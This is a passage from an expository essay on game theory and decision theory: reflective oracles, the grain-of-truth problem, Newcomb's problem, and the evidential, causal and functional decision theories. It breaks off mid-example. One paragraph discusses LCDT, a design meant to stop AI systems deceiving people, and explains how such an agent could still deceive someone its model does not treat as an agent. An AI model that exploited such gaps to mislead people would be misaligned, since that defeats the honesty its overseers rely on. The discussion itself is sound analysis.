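If *τ* is 1.5, about 22% of players take no steps, 33% take one and 25% take two. A two-step player thinks everybody else takes either no steps or one, in a ratio of two to three. This player expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and guesses 27 instead of 22. A three-step player guesses 24. The group's average guess is a little under 34, within the range of 20 to 35 that experimenters typically find.

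Camerer and colleagues estimated *τ* for 24 groups who had played guessing games, with a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30. The estimate was about 1 for a group of company chief executives and a group of 80-year-olds, 3.0 for one group of Caltech students, and 3.7 for game theorists. In another version of the game, raising the stakes from $1 to $4 per person at least doubled *τ*. The model also fitted choices better than Nash equilibrium in all five sets of other games they tested, though the advantage was very small in one, a game in which twelve players decide whether to enter a market. The fit was only a little worse when they predicted the choices in one data set using a *τ* estimated from others.

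The model also makes some bad predictions. When only two people play the guessing game, the lower number always wins, so anyone who takes even one step should guess 0. People choose 0 more often in two-player games than in three-player ones, but not nearly as often as the model implies. In three of the other games, many people chose an equilibrium move that no number of steps leads to.

In the stag hunt, common knowledge of rationality allows hunters to choose either stag or hare, while the cognitive hierarchy model gives a definite answer. A one-step player thinks the other hunter is 50% likely to hunt stag, which is below the 75% needed to justify hunting stag, so this player hunts hare. Players who take more steps do the same, and with a *τ* of 1.5 only about 11% of hunters go after the stag. If the players who take no steps all hunted stag by habit, everyone else would too. The prediction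 therefore depends heavily on how players behave when they don't think about the others, which the model assumes without explaining.

Players in these models need only modest computing power, though a *k*-step player has to repeat the calculations of all players who take fewer steps. The larger drawback is that no player correctly models another who takes the same number of steps. If Row and Column both take two steps, each wrongly thinks it has reasoned one step further than the other. Camerer and colleagues also tried a version in which players realise that others may think as far as they do. It fitted five data sets less well and was harder to solve, because players' beliefs about others at their own step had to match what those others would do.

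### Learning from repeated play

Row and Column may not have to understand each other from the start if they meet often enough. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved a theorem about this in 1993. As Wyeth and colleagues explain it, the players repeat the same game for ever, see all of each other's moves, and know their own payoffs. Each assigns probabilities to the other's possible strategies, updates them as the game goes on, and maximises expected utility, giving later rounds less weight. If each player's initial beliefs give some positive probability, however small, to the other's actual strategy, then play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Kalai and Lehrer called this probability a *grain of truth*.

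Even a small grain of truth is enough for Row to learn. Suppose Column's strategy is deterministic and Row's initial beliefs give it a probability of 1%. Those initial beliefs must then give a probability of at least 1% to the whole sequence of moves Column actually makes, however long it gets. Each time Column makes a move that Row thought no more than 50% likely, the probability of the sequence at least halves. This can happen at most six times, because seven halvings would bring the probability below 1%.

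It is hard to find a set of strategies that includes both what players expect from each other and what they want to do themselves. One simple set that works comes from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each player expects the other to cooperate up to some round, or forever, and to defect permanently after that round or after either player defects. If Row is sure that Column will stop cooperating after round 10, a reasonably patient Row will cooperate for nine rounds and defect from round 10 onwards, getting 4 instead of 3 in that round. Column's beliefs already allow for this strategy because it is of the same kind. But the set is very small, and if Column forgives defections, Row's beliefs don't include Column's strategy and the theorem no longer applies.

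Matching pennies shows the problem with larger sets. Suppose Row's best strategy, given Row's beliefs, is deterministic. Column could then work out what Row is about to show and show the opposite. If Row's beliefs gave this strategy any weight, Row would learn to predict it and start to win. But Row always loses to it, so Row's beliefs can't contain a grain of truth about this Column. Giving Row more computing power doesn't help, because Column could invert Row's new strategy in the same way.

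John Nachbar turned this kind of difficulty into a general theorem in 1997. In games like matching pennies, he proved, no set of strategies has all of these properties:

- Each player learns to predict the other.
- Simple changes to a strategy in the set, such as swapping heads and tails, give another strategy in the set.
- For every strategy in the set that randomises, there is a deterministic one that only makes moves to which the randomising one gives some minimum probability.
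- Each player always has a nearly best reply in the set.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young found another obstacle in 2001. A rational player in matching pennies randomises only if they expect exactly the same payoff from heads and tails. Foster and Young changed the payoffs by small random amounts, which makes an exact tie almost impossible. The players then don't randomise, so either they fail to predict each other or at least one of them could expect to win more by playing differently.

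Kalai and Lehrer's theorem assumes that players can do any computation needed to find the best plan for an infinite future, and it applies only if their beliefs already contain a grain of truth. For more than twenty years, nobody found a rich set of strategies that guaranteed one.

### Predictions that survive being acted on

The set that theorists eventually found came from separate work on how programs could predict each other. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) imagine Row and Column as deterministic programs playing matching pennies, with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of each other's code. If Row predicts Column by running Column's program, and Column does the same with Row's, neither program ever finishes. Even if both did finish, they couldn't both predict correctly and choose the best response, because whichever sides the coins show, one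 player would have done better to show the opposite side of its coin.

A *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program will eventually stop, doesn't solve this. Row could use it to predict an ordinary program. But if Column also uses the oracle, Column is no longer an ordinary program, and the oracle can't in general answer questions about Column.

Two agents can each contain a model of the other if both can consult a *reflective oracle*, which Fallenstein and colleagues describe. The oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than *p*?", including questions about programs that consult the same oracle. It answers yes if the probability is higher than *p* and no if it is lower. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random, which prevents paradoxes. For example, a program could ask whether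 it is more than 50% likely to output 1, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Any definite answer would be false. But if the oracle says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

The players in their model use causal decision theory (CDT), which judges an act by what it would cause. Row compares how well it would do by showing heads with how well it would do by showing tails, while leaving Column's program as it is. Row can't work out these two expected utilities by running Column's program. Instead, Row writes a small program that outputs 1 with the following probability, and asks the oracle whether this is greater than 1/2:

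$$\frac{u(\text{heads})-u(\text{tails})+1}{2}$$

If Column shows heads with probability *q*, then heads is worth *q* to Row and tails is worth 1 − *q*, so the formula equals *q*. In effect, Row asks whether Column is more likely than not to show heads. By the same calculation, Column asks whether Row is more likely than not to show tails. Each player shows heads if the answer is yes.

If *q* were greater than 1/2, Row would certainly show heads, so Column would certainly show tails and *q* would be 0. If *q* were less than 1/2, Row would certainly show tails, so Column would certainly show heads and *q* would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so each player must show heads exactly half the time, which requires the oracle to answer both questions at random. A generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some oracle gives consistent answers to all such questions at once.

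Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players who choose in this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium there is an oracle that produces it. In the stag hunt, both hunters hunt stag under one oracle, both hunt hares under another, and each hunts stag with probability 3/4 under a third. The theorem explains how two players can predict each other without an endless calculation, but whether they hunt stag or hares depends on the oracle. Each hunter still maximises expected utility, but gets its beliefs about the other from the shared oracle, which it could not replace with more reasoning of its own.

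*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) used reflective oracles to build the kind of set that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem needs. This set contains every environment that a randomising program with access to the oracle could simulate. An agent that starts with suitable probabilities for all these environments and maximises expected utility is itself such a program. The environments it considers therefore include ones that contain other equally powerful agents.

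According to Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2016 paper, this didn't fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. The 2016 paper focused on players who don't know the rules of the game, and only suggested that the same method would work for Bayesian players in a known, repeated game. The 2025 paper proves that it does. It constructs a single strategy that mixes all the strategies in the set and is itself in the set. If each player uses this mixture as its initial belief about each opponent, the player's best reply is also in the set. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies, so play approaches a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round end up showing heads about half the time.

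The set avoids Nachbar's theorem because some of its randomising strategies have no deterministic counterpart. Wyeth and colleagues give the example of a strategy that works through a list of all the programs. In each round, it uses the oracle to find what the next program would do and does the opposite, so it differs from every deterministic program on the list at least once. Foster and Young's argument doesn't apply either, because it requires payoffs that can vary by any amount, and the set only allows for games that programs with the oracle can describe. The oracle can also make two options exactly equal in value when the players need to randomise.

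If the players don't know the rules, maximising expected utility may not be enough, because a player may decide that trying anything new is too dangerous. Both papers therefore use *Thompson sampling*. Each player picks a hypothesis at random, with the probability the player currently assigns to it, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. The probability that each player's strategy is nearly a best reply then approaches 1, even if the players don't know at first that anyone else exists.

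All of this takes more than an ordinary computer can do, but some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right answers. There is no general way to tell when the guesses have settled, so an agent that must act by a deadline has no guarantee that its latest guess is good. The theorems show that agents can consistently contain models of equally powerful agents, but not how quickly real agents could get close to this.

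Researchers have also recently studied how an agent could predict itself. Wyeth and colleagues apply their method to an agent that predicts its own future moves as it would another player's, and chooses its next move based on those predictions instead of planning ahead. They show that the set of strategies such an agent uses to predict itself can include its own strategy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) presents a framework for multi-agent learning in which agents are part of the environment they predict. The framework includes a version of Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction, which treats the data as the output of a randomly chosen program. The original method is not computable either, although programs can approximate it.

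The assumption that all the players use the same oracle may be a bigger problem than computing power. Wyeth and colleagues say that this assumption is critical and hard to justify, and suggest that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind. The assumption plays much the same role as the common prior in Aumann's model. Suppose Row and Column are strangers, each with its own valid reflective oracle. If both hunters go after the stag under Row's oracle, but both go after hares under Column's, Row will wait for the stag alone and get nothing.

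## What changes when my choice is evidence about yours?

If Row and Column think alike, Row's choice is evidence about Column's even without a shared oracle, although it has no effect on it. Suppose they learned the same habits from the same people and weigh the same considerations. Whatever Row decides, Column has probably decided too. Philosophers disagree about whether Row should use this evidence, and they have mostly debated the question using a puzzle with only one player.

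### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already guessed what the agent will do, and she put the million in the opaque box only if she expected the agent to take that box alone. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), 99% of her past predictions were right.

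Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, whatever the opaque box contains. But people who take only the opaque box nearly always find $1 million in it, while people who take both nearly always find it empty.

The philosopher Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that a Prisoner's Dilemma is two of these puzzles side by side. In his dilemma, each of two prisoners can take $1,000 or leave it, and each gets a million if the *other* leaves the thousand. So each prisoner has a thousand for the taking, and perhaps a million that nothing they do now can affect. The one remaining difference from Newcomb's problem is that the million depends on another prisoner's choice instead of a prediction. Lewis removes that difference in steps:

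1. The prediction needn't come before the choice, as long as the choice can't affect it.
2. Nobody has to make a prediction at all. A machine could run some process whose result would justify one, and pay out accordingly.
3. A good process of this kind is to put a replica of the agent in the same situation and see what it does.
4. The most readily available replica is another person in the same situation, such as the other prisoner.

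The example game has the same form. Row gets 1 for defecting and a separate 3 if Column cooperates, so Row's four possible payoffs are 3, 0, 4 and 1. Philosophers call a Column who thinks exactly like Row a *psychological twin*, and their game the twin Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Two ways to take the average

Evidential decision theory (EDT), which Richard Jeffrey set out in 1965, judges an act by how good the world probably is, given that the agent performs it. Causal decision theory (CDT), which the players with the reflective oracle used, counts only what the act would cause. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, put the two in one notation. In a slightly simplified form, where the states *s* are things the act *a* can't influence, such as Column's move, the formulas are:

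$$EDT(a)=\sum_{s}P(s\mid a)\,u(a,s)\qquad\qquad CDT(a)=\sum_{s}P(s)\,u(a,s)$$

*P*(*s* | *a*) is the probability of the state given that the agent performs the act. If the act is no evidence about the state, this equals *P*(*s*) and the theories agree, as they do about the cook's egg. They also agree about the hunter who follows Row's tracks, provided Row's choice is no evidence about what kind of hunter Column is. CDT is close to Savage's theory with an added rule about which states to use. Everitt and colleagues point out that Savage's scheme can accommodate either theory, depending on which probabilities the theorist uses.

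CDT has several versions. In a 1972 letter to Lewis, Robert Stalnaker suggested using the probability of the conditional "if I did this, that would be so". Lewis and Skyrms each avoided conditionals by building the causal facts into the states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, these versions make the same recommendations wherever their background assumptions hold.

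In the example game, suppose Column cooperates with probability *q*, or matches Row's choice with probability *p*:

| | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3*q* | 3*p* |
| **Row defects** | 4*q* + (1 − *q*) = 3*q* + 1 | 4(1 − *p*) + *p* = 4 − 3*p* |

For CDT, defecting is better by 1 whatever *q* is. For EDT, cooperating is better if 3*p* is greater than 4 − 3*p*, or if *p* is above 2/3. With a 90% chance of a match, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.3. With a 60% chance, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 2.2, so an evidential decision theorist defects too.

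By Lewis's general rule, the theories disagree when the average of two probabilities is above (1 + *r*)/2. These are the probability of a match if the agent cooperates and the probability of a match if it defects, and *r* is the value of the small prize divided by the value of the large one. In the example game *r* is 1/3, so the average must be above 2/3. In Newcomb's problem *r* is 1/1,000 if only money counts, so the theories disagree even if the predictor is right just 50.1% of the time.

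This matters because real players are rarely twins. Lewis thought that ordinary people often resemble each other enough, and that Prisoner's Dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life". Everitt and colleagues make a similar point about employers who guess which employees they can trust, and parents who guess what their children are up to. How close the resemblance must be depends on the payoffs. It must be close when the temptation to defect is large compared with the value of the other player's cooperation.

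### Control and earnings

The case for CDT is that deliberation is about what the agent can control. The opaque box is full or empty before the agent starts thinking, so leaving the thousand behind only makes the agent a thousand poorer. A friend who could see into the box would recommend taking both boxes, whatever she saw. An agent who still leaves the thousand does so because that would be good news about the opaque box. Lewis calls this "an irrational policy of managing the news". He would defect against another prisoner even if both were certain to decide alike, because his choice has no effect on the other's.

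Many people find that last part hard to accept. Leslie (1991) imagines a universe in two halves, with his perfect double in the other half. If he wants a bird killed there, he only has to throw a stone the right way here. He calls this "quasi-causing" and considers it as good as real causing for making sure things get done. Causal decision theorists such as Howard Sobel don't think certainty about the prediction changes the right choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on their view, an agent who takes one box from a perfect predictor is sure to get the million but would still have done better by taking both.

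The case for EDT is that its followers end up richer. Suppose 1,000 people take one box, 1,000 people take both, and the predictor is right about 99% of each group:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One-boxers** | 990 people get $1,000,000 | 10 people get $0 | $990,000 |
| **Two-boxers** | 10 people get $1,001,000 | 990 people get $1,000 | $11,000 |

The same happens in the example game if players meet opponents who make the same choice as they do 90% of the time. Cooperators average 2.7 and defectors 1.3. One-boxers often ask two-boxers why they end up with less money if two-boxing is the rational choice.

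Lewis answered in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that two-boxers never had a chance at the million. He argued that their opaque box was already empty when they chose, and that the predictor had reserved her millions for irrational people. The table supports him on one point. Two-boxers got $1,000 more than one-boxers whose opaque box had the same contents, whether it was full or empty. One-boxers are richer on average because the predictor gave most of them a full box.

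Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor doesn't reward irrationality. She doesn't care how people reach their decisions, and anybody can get the million by predictably taking one box. That is fair, but to do so predictably, an agent must already be disposed to take one box before she makes her prediction. Causal decision theorists can agree that an agent who sees the problem coming should turn itself into a one-boxer in advance, and still hold that an agent already facing the boxes should take both. The earnings argument is therefore much stronger as advice to someone designing an agent than as advice to an agent already facing the boxes.

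Most of the recent literature hasn't changed this picture much. Adam Bales argues in *Richness and rationality* that the earnings argument doesn't settle the debate. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* (2021), a two-boxer concludes that the sign of a rational chooser is the wealth it creates over the long run, not the wealth it has. By that measure, a defecting Row presumably gets credit for the 1 it adds and no blame for the 3 that Column withheld. In a 2009 survey cited by Everitt and colleagues, 31.4% of 931 philosophers favoured two boxes and 21.3% favoured one.

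### The smoking lesion

A different case makes EDT look worse. In an imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause cancer. A lesion makes people love smoking, and it also gives them cancer 99% of the time. People without the lesion get cancer 1% of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares set the value of smoking at 1,000 and the value of avoiding cancer at 1,000,000. (Everybody knows that real smoking does cause cancer, so Everitt and colleagues prefer a story about a parasite that makes people want to pet kittens.)

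Suppose that 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have the lesion. The probability of cancer is then 79.4% for a smoker and 20.6% for a non-smoker. EDT's formula values smoking at 206,000 + 1,000 = 207,000 and refraining at 794,000. So EDT recommends refraining because smoking is evidence of the lesion, even though refraining does nothing to prevent cancer. CDT recommends smoking, which is better by 1,000 whether or not the agent has the lesion. Most people find CDT's answer obvious in this case.

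The smoking lesion is also a problem for the earnings argument. Non-smokers do far better than smokers on average, so simply comparing averages would favour refraining too. Yudkowsky and Soares separate the two cases by imagining that a CDT agent can bind itself in advance. The agent would commit to taking one box before the predictor makes her prediction, since that would get it the million, but it would refuse to commit to not smoking, since that wouldn't make cancer any less likely. The comparison that matters to a designer is therefore between ways of choosing, because changing how the agent chooses affects the prediction but not the lesion.

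Defenders of EDT have another answer, called the *tickle defence*. The lesion presumably leads people to smoke by causing a craving, so an agent who notices the craving already has evidence of the lesion. If 80% of people with the craving have the lesion, whether or not they smoke, then smoking gives the agent no further evidence. The probability of cancer is 79.4% either way, so EDT now values smoking at 207,000 and refraining at 206,000, and recommends smoking.

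Ellery Eells extended this to Newcomb's problem in the early 1980s. The predictor presumably bases her guess on the agent's beliefs and desires, which also produce the choice. An agent that knows its own beliefs and desires already knows everything its choice could reveal about the prediction, so EDT recommends taking both boxes. By the same reasoning, a Row that knows its own motives well enough would defect against its twin. The defence answers the lesion objection to EDT, but EDT then no longer recommends the cooperation that made it attractive.

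It also requires the agent to know a lot about itself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Lewis objected that some agents don't know their own beliefs and desires, and a decision theory should advise them too. Paul Horwich added that an agent might know its beliefs and desires without knowing how they will lead to a choice, in which case the choice is still informative. This seems especially likely with a twin. If Row already knew what its reasoning would conclude, it wouldn't need to reason, and that conclusion is what it shares with Column.

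Eells replied with a version in which the agent learns about itself as it deliberates. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023), develops this idea for Newcomb's problem and argues that the right kind of deliberation does break the link between the choice and the prediction. He describes his proposal as modest. Evidential and causal decision theory may still disagree if the predictor knows more about how the agent makes decisions than the agent does.

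### Death in Damascus

CDT also has a hard case, Allan Gibbard and William Harper's *Death in Damascus* (1978). A man in Damascus meets Death, who says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man can stay where he is or ride to Aleppo. Death works from an appointment book that was written weeks ago, using very reliable predictions of where the man will be. The man dies only if he is in the city named in the book.

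Suppose the predictions are right 90% of the time, and count survival as 1 and death as 0. If the man thinks he will go to Aleppo with probability *x*, he should think that Death will be there with probability 0.9*x* + 0.1(1 − *x*), or 0.1 + 0.8*x*. According to CDT, that is also his chance of surviving if he stays in Damascus, and his chance of surviving in Aleppo is 0.9 − 0.8*x*. So if he is sure he will ride to Aleppo, Damascus looks safer, by 0.9 to 0.1. If he changes his mind and is sure he will stay, Aleppo looks safer by the same margin.

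EDT avoids this problem. His chance of surviving is 0.1 whether we condition on his going to Aleppo or on his staying, so EDT recommends staying, which saves him the price of a camel.

The twin Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't cause this instability, because defecting is always ahead by 1. If Row starts leaning towards cooperation, it should think Column is more likely to cooperate, but that raises the value of both options equally.

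#### Ratifiability

In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), Jeffrey proposed that an agent should choose an act that still looks best once the agent has decided on it. He called such an act *ratifiable*. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, gives an exact definition. Let *U*(*b* | *a*) be the value of act *b* using the probabilities the agent would have if it learned that it was going to do *a*:

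$$U(b\mid a)=\sum_{s}P(s\mid a)\,u(b,s)$$

Then *a* is ratifiable if *U*(*a* | *a*) is at least as great as *U*(*b* | *a*) for every alternative *b*.

Suppose a twin matches Row's choice with probability *p*. If Row assumes that it will cooperate, cooperating is worth 3*p* but defecting would be worth 3*p* + 1, so cooperation isn't ratifiable. If Row assumes that it will defect, defecting is worth 4 − 3*p* and cooperating would be worth only 3 − 3*p*, so defection is ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable. Jeffrey wanted this result because the problem had convinced him that his own theory sometimes gave the wrong answer, and he hoped to correct it without bringing in causes.

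Skyrms doubts that the definition avoids causal judgements. To apply it, someone has to pick out states that the act can't influence, which takes a judgement about causes. Anyone who has made that judgement can use the CDT formula directly. Jeffrey later conceded that ratifiability doesn't make the two theories agree in every case.

Skyrms finds a more important use for ratifiability in game theory. In a correlated equilibrium, a hunter told to hunt stag has no reason to disobey, so hunting stag is ratifiable. Skyrms shows that Aumann's theorem implicitly relies on this property. Ratifiability also explains why Aumann's players never cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, however closely their choices are correlated.

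Some problems have several ratifiable acts. In the stag hunt, suppose that each hunter matches the other with probability 0.9. If Row supposes that it will hunt stag, stag is worth 3.6 and hare 3. If it supposes that it will hunt hare, stag is worth 0.4 and hare 3. Both acts are ratifiable, so a causal decision theorist who has no other evidence could end up with either. EDT recommends stag to both hunters because it compares 3.6 for stag with 3 for hare.

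In the Damascus case, neither city is a ratifiable choice. If the man can toss a coin that Death can't predict, then tossing it is ratifiable, since Death is equally likely to be in either city and no other plan does better. This is the same solution as in matching pennies. But Skyrms warns against relying on it, because randomising might carry a penalty, and a good enough predictor might foresee that the man will toss a coin, or even how it will land.

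#### Deliberation as a process

The man could also deliberate as the hunters did in Skyrms's model. He might start out 70% inclined to go to Aleppo. He thinks Death will be in Aleppo with probability 0.66, so Damascus looks better and he becomes less inclined to go to Aleppo. If he keeps adjusting in small enough steps, he ends up at 50%, where both cities look equally good and he has no reason to adjust further.

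Even if his deliberation ends in probabilities like these, the man still has to be somewhere at midnight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce both accept that rational deliberation can end this way. Arntzenius, unlike Joyce, thinks the regret the man will feel wherever he goes counts against his choice. Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood object that deliberation ought to end in an act.

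More recent work tries to rank acts that aren't ratifiable. In *The causal decision theorist's guide to managing the news* (2020), Gallow distinguishes two kinds of news an act can bring: that the world is good, and that the act is in a position to make it better. He and David Barnett measure how ratifiable an act is by *U*(*a* | *a*) − *U*(*b* | *a*), and prefer the act with the higher score.

In one of Skyrms's examples, a demon who never errs predicts which of two acts the agent will choose. The agent loses 50 for choosing the first act if the demon predicted it, and 100 for choosing the second if he predicted that, but would lose nothing if he were wrong. The acts score −50 and −100, so by this rule the agent should choose the first, which seems sensible. (Deliberation in small steps would instead settle on a 2/3 probability for the first act, where the expected loss from each is about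 33.) In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting scores 1 and cooperating scores −1. Jack Spencer has found cases in which the rule forbids an option with better prospects than all the others, and causal decision theorists haven't agreed on a solution.

### Probabilities for one's own acts

The man in Damascus assigned a probability to his own ride to Aleppo. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn deny that an agent can assign a probability to its own choice while deliberating. Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction.

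One reason to agree with them is that the usual way of measuring an agent's probabilities, by the bets it will accept, doesn't work for its own choices. If somebody offers Row a bet at even odds that it will cooperate, Row can win by cooperating. Its willingness to bet therefore shows what it is prepared to do, but little about how likely it thought cooperation was beforehand.

If Levi and Spohn are right, EDT has a serious problem. The standard definition of *P*(*s* | *a*) is the probability of *s* and *a* together, divided by the probability of *a*, so it can't be applied if the act has no probability. Ratifiability has the same problem. The CDT formula doesn't include the probability of the act, but Levi also rejected Joyce's version of CDT because it allows agents to assign probabilities to their own acts.

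Joyce replied that CDT can do without these probabilities, but that agents may legitimately have them. Betting is a bad way to measure them because the bet can change them, but that doesn't mean they don't exist, just as a liquid has a temperature even if a thermometer slightly warms or cools it. Joyce also thinks that an agent who regards itself as free needn't base its opinion about what it will do on its past record, because its decision gives it new evidence.

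Joyce's argument seems stronger. Someone who is still reading a menu can be fairly sure that they will order the soup again. Row might also get the conditional probabilities EDT needs without predicting its own choice. If it has seen the records of a thousand earlier pairs of twins, it can know that 90% of cooperators met a cooperator and 90% of defectors met a defector, without any opinion about which group it will join. Levi's point holds only when an agent is certain what it will do. The agent then can't use EDT to compare the alternatives, because conditioning on an option with probability zero means dividing by zero.

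### What each theory makes of the other player

Causal decision theory (CDT) treats Column's move as a fixed fact that Row's choice can't affect, like the state of the egg, even though Row may not know what the move is. Row can still use the resemblance between them to predict Column's move, but the resemblance doesn't influence which move Row makes. Suppose there is a fee of 2 to play the example game against a twin who matches Row 90% of the time. If Row follows CDT and knows that it does, it can foresee that it will defect and that Column probably will too. It therefore expects 1.3 from the game and should refuse to pay the fee.

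If Row is an evidential decision theorist, it treats its own choice as evidence about Column's move, because the two are correlated. Row expects 2.7 from cooperating, so it pays the fee and comes out 0.7 ahead on average. Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, also has Row cooperate, but because both moves are outputs of the same decision function. All of these theories describe Row as maximising an average payoff, and none has it defer to Column.

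*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* describes a design that goes further than CDT in treating other agents as fixed. The "L" stands for "lonely". Like a CDT agent, an LCDT agent uses a causal model, but before choosing, it cuts the last link in every path from its decision to any other agent's decision or to its own later decisions. It then fills in those decisions using a fixed prior over what it will do itself. The design is meant to stop AI systems from deceiving people, because an agent that believes it can't affect what people do has no reason to mislead them.

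The belief is often false, which makes LCDT bad at ordinary cooperation. In the stag hunt where Column usually follows Row's tracks, a CDT agent goes after the stag. An LCDT agent whose prior gives it an even chance of hunting either animal puts the probability that Column hunts stag at 0.5 whatever it does, so it goes after the hare. It wouldn't ask a person to open a door, because it thinks the request would make no difference. LCDT's supporters hope to use it mainly for imitating other reasoners, where it has less need to influence anyone. LCDT also depends on a model that labels agents as agents. If the model represents a person as a mechanism in which no single part counts as an agent, there is no link to cut, and an LCDT agent can have the same reasons to deceive that person as any other agent.

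## How do logical decision theories describe agents that reason alike?

An LCDT agent cuts every link between its own choice and anyone else's. Logical decision theories (LDT) instead add a link that CDT leaves out. If Row and Column reach their moves by the same reasoning, they will reach the same conclusion, so under these theories Row should choose as if it were settling both moves.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that two systems computing the same function *subjunctively depend* on it. If people in Paris and Tokyo each type 6288 + 1048 into a pocket calculator, both calculators show 7336 because they compute the same function, even though neither affects the other. The calculators needn't have a common origin, since two civilisations that never met could each build one and get the same sum. But if both calculators happen to be pink, their colours are merely correlated, because the one in Tokyo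 would still be pink if the one in Paris were green.

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in a 2009 blog post, and Yudkowsky published *Timeless Decision Theory* in 2010. A timeless decision theorist chooses as if it were fixing the output of the abstract computation it carries out. Functional decision theory (FDT) keeps that idea and expresses it in a formula modelled on CDT's. Levinstein and Soares presented FDT to philosophers in a peer-reviewed journal article, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020).

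### The formula

$$\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x)=\underset{a\in A}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}\left(V\mid do\left(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{x})=a\right)\right)$$

- *P* is the agent's probability distribution over everything in its model of the situation.
- *G* is a graph whose arrows show what depends on what, including what depends on the results of computations.
- *x* is what the agent has observed.
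- *A* is the set of available actions and *a* is one of them. "Argmax" picks the action for which the expression to its right is highest.
- *V* is the utility of the outcome, and 𝔼 is its average.
- *do*, an operator introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets a variable to a value, recalculates everything downstream of it, and leaves the rest alone.
- The underlined expression is a variable inside the model. It stands for the output of the agent's own procedure when its inputs are *P*, *G* and *x*. The agent doesn't need to know this output in advance to have a variable for it.

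CDT has nearly the same formula, except that *do* applies to the agent's physical act. In FDT it applies to the output of the procedure. Arrows lead from that output to the agent's act, but also to any other agent who runs the procedure and to any predictor who has modelled it. (FDT also treats *x* differently, which matters when the agent sees a prediction before choosing.)

### A one-in-three chance of a twin

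So far Row's twin has either been perfect or matched Row at some known rate. Suppose instead that Column runs Row's procedure with probability *r*, and otherwise decides in some unrelated way and cooperates with probability *c*. Row's expected payoffs in the example game are then:

| | Column runs Row's procedure (*r*) | Column decides some other way (1 − *r*) |
|---|---|---|
| **The procedure outputs "cooperate"** | 3 | 3*c* |
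| **The procedure outputs "defect"** | 1 | 3*c* + 1 |

Compared with defecting, cooperating raises Row's payoff by 2 if Column shares Row's procedure and lowers it by 1 if Column doesn't. So cooperating is better when 2*r* is greater than 1 − *r*, or when *r* is above 1/3. The rate *c* changes Row's expected payoffs, but not which move is better. If *r* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.2, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 1.3. If *c* rises to 0.8, they are worth 2.7 and 2.2.

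EDT gives the same answer, provided Row's move is not evidence about whether Column shares Row's procedure. Column cooperates with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*c* if Row cooperates, and (1 − *r*)*c* if Row defects. Row's cooperation therefore raises the probability that Column cooperates by *r*. Column's cooperation adds 3 to Row's payoff, and Row gives up 1 by cooperating, so cooperating is better when 3*r* > 1. This is equivalent to Lewis's condition, because the average chance of a match is (1 + *r*)/2, which is above 2/3 exactly when *r* is above 1/3.

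A causal decision theorist will object that defecting still yields 1 more whatever Column does. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this argument changes Row's move while holding fixed the output of the procedure that produces it. They compare it to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. Their answer applies only to the part of *r* that comes from Column using the same procedure as Row. When Column decides in some other way, FDT accepts the dominance argument and counts cooperating as a loss of 1 for Row.

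### Correlation without a shared procedure

EDT and FDT disagree when something other than shared reasoning links the two moves. Suppose the organisers of the game pair people from the same town. Because upbringing differs between towns, nearly everyone cooperates in some towns and nearly everyone defects in others, and in 90% of recorded pairs both players made the same move. Row has lost its memory and doesn't know which town it comes from. Column acts from habit and has never weighed the considerations that Row is weighing.

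An evidential decision theorist cooperates here, because cooperating is evidence that Row comes from a cooperative town and that Column does too. By the earlier arithmetic, cooperating has an expected value of 2.7, against 1.3 for defecting. But under FDT Row defects, because Column's habits would be the same even if Row's procedure output something else.

The example is artificial, since a Row that knew its home town would learn nothing from its own move. Yudkowsky and Soares have a better one, which they take from earlier work by Soares and Benja Fallenstein. A homeowner hears a rumour of termites that would do $1,000,000 of damage. A stranger who never lies and predicts people perfectly finds out whether the rumour is true. She then sends a letter asking for $1,000, but only if exactly one of these is true:

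- There are no termites, and the owner will pay on getting the letter.
- There are termites, and the owner won't pay.

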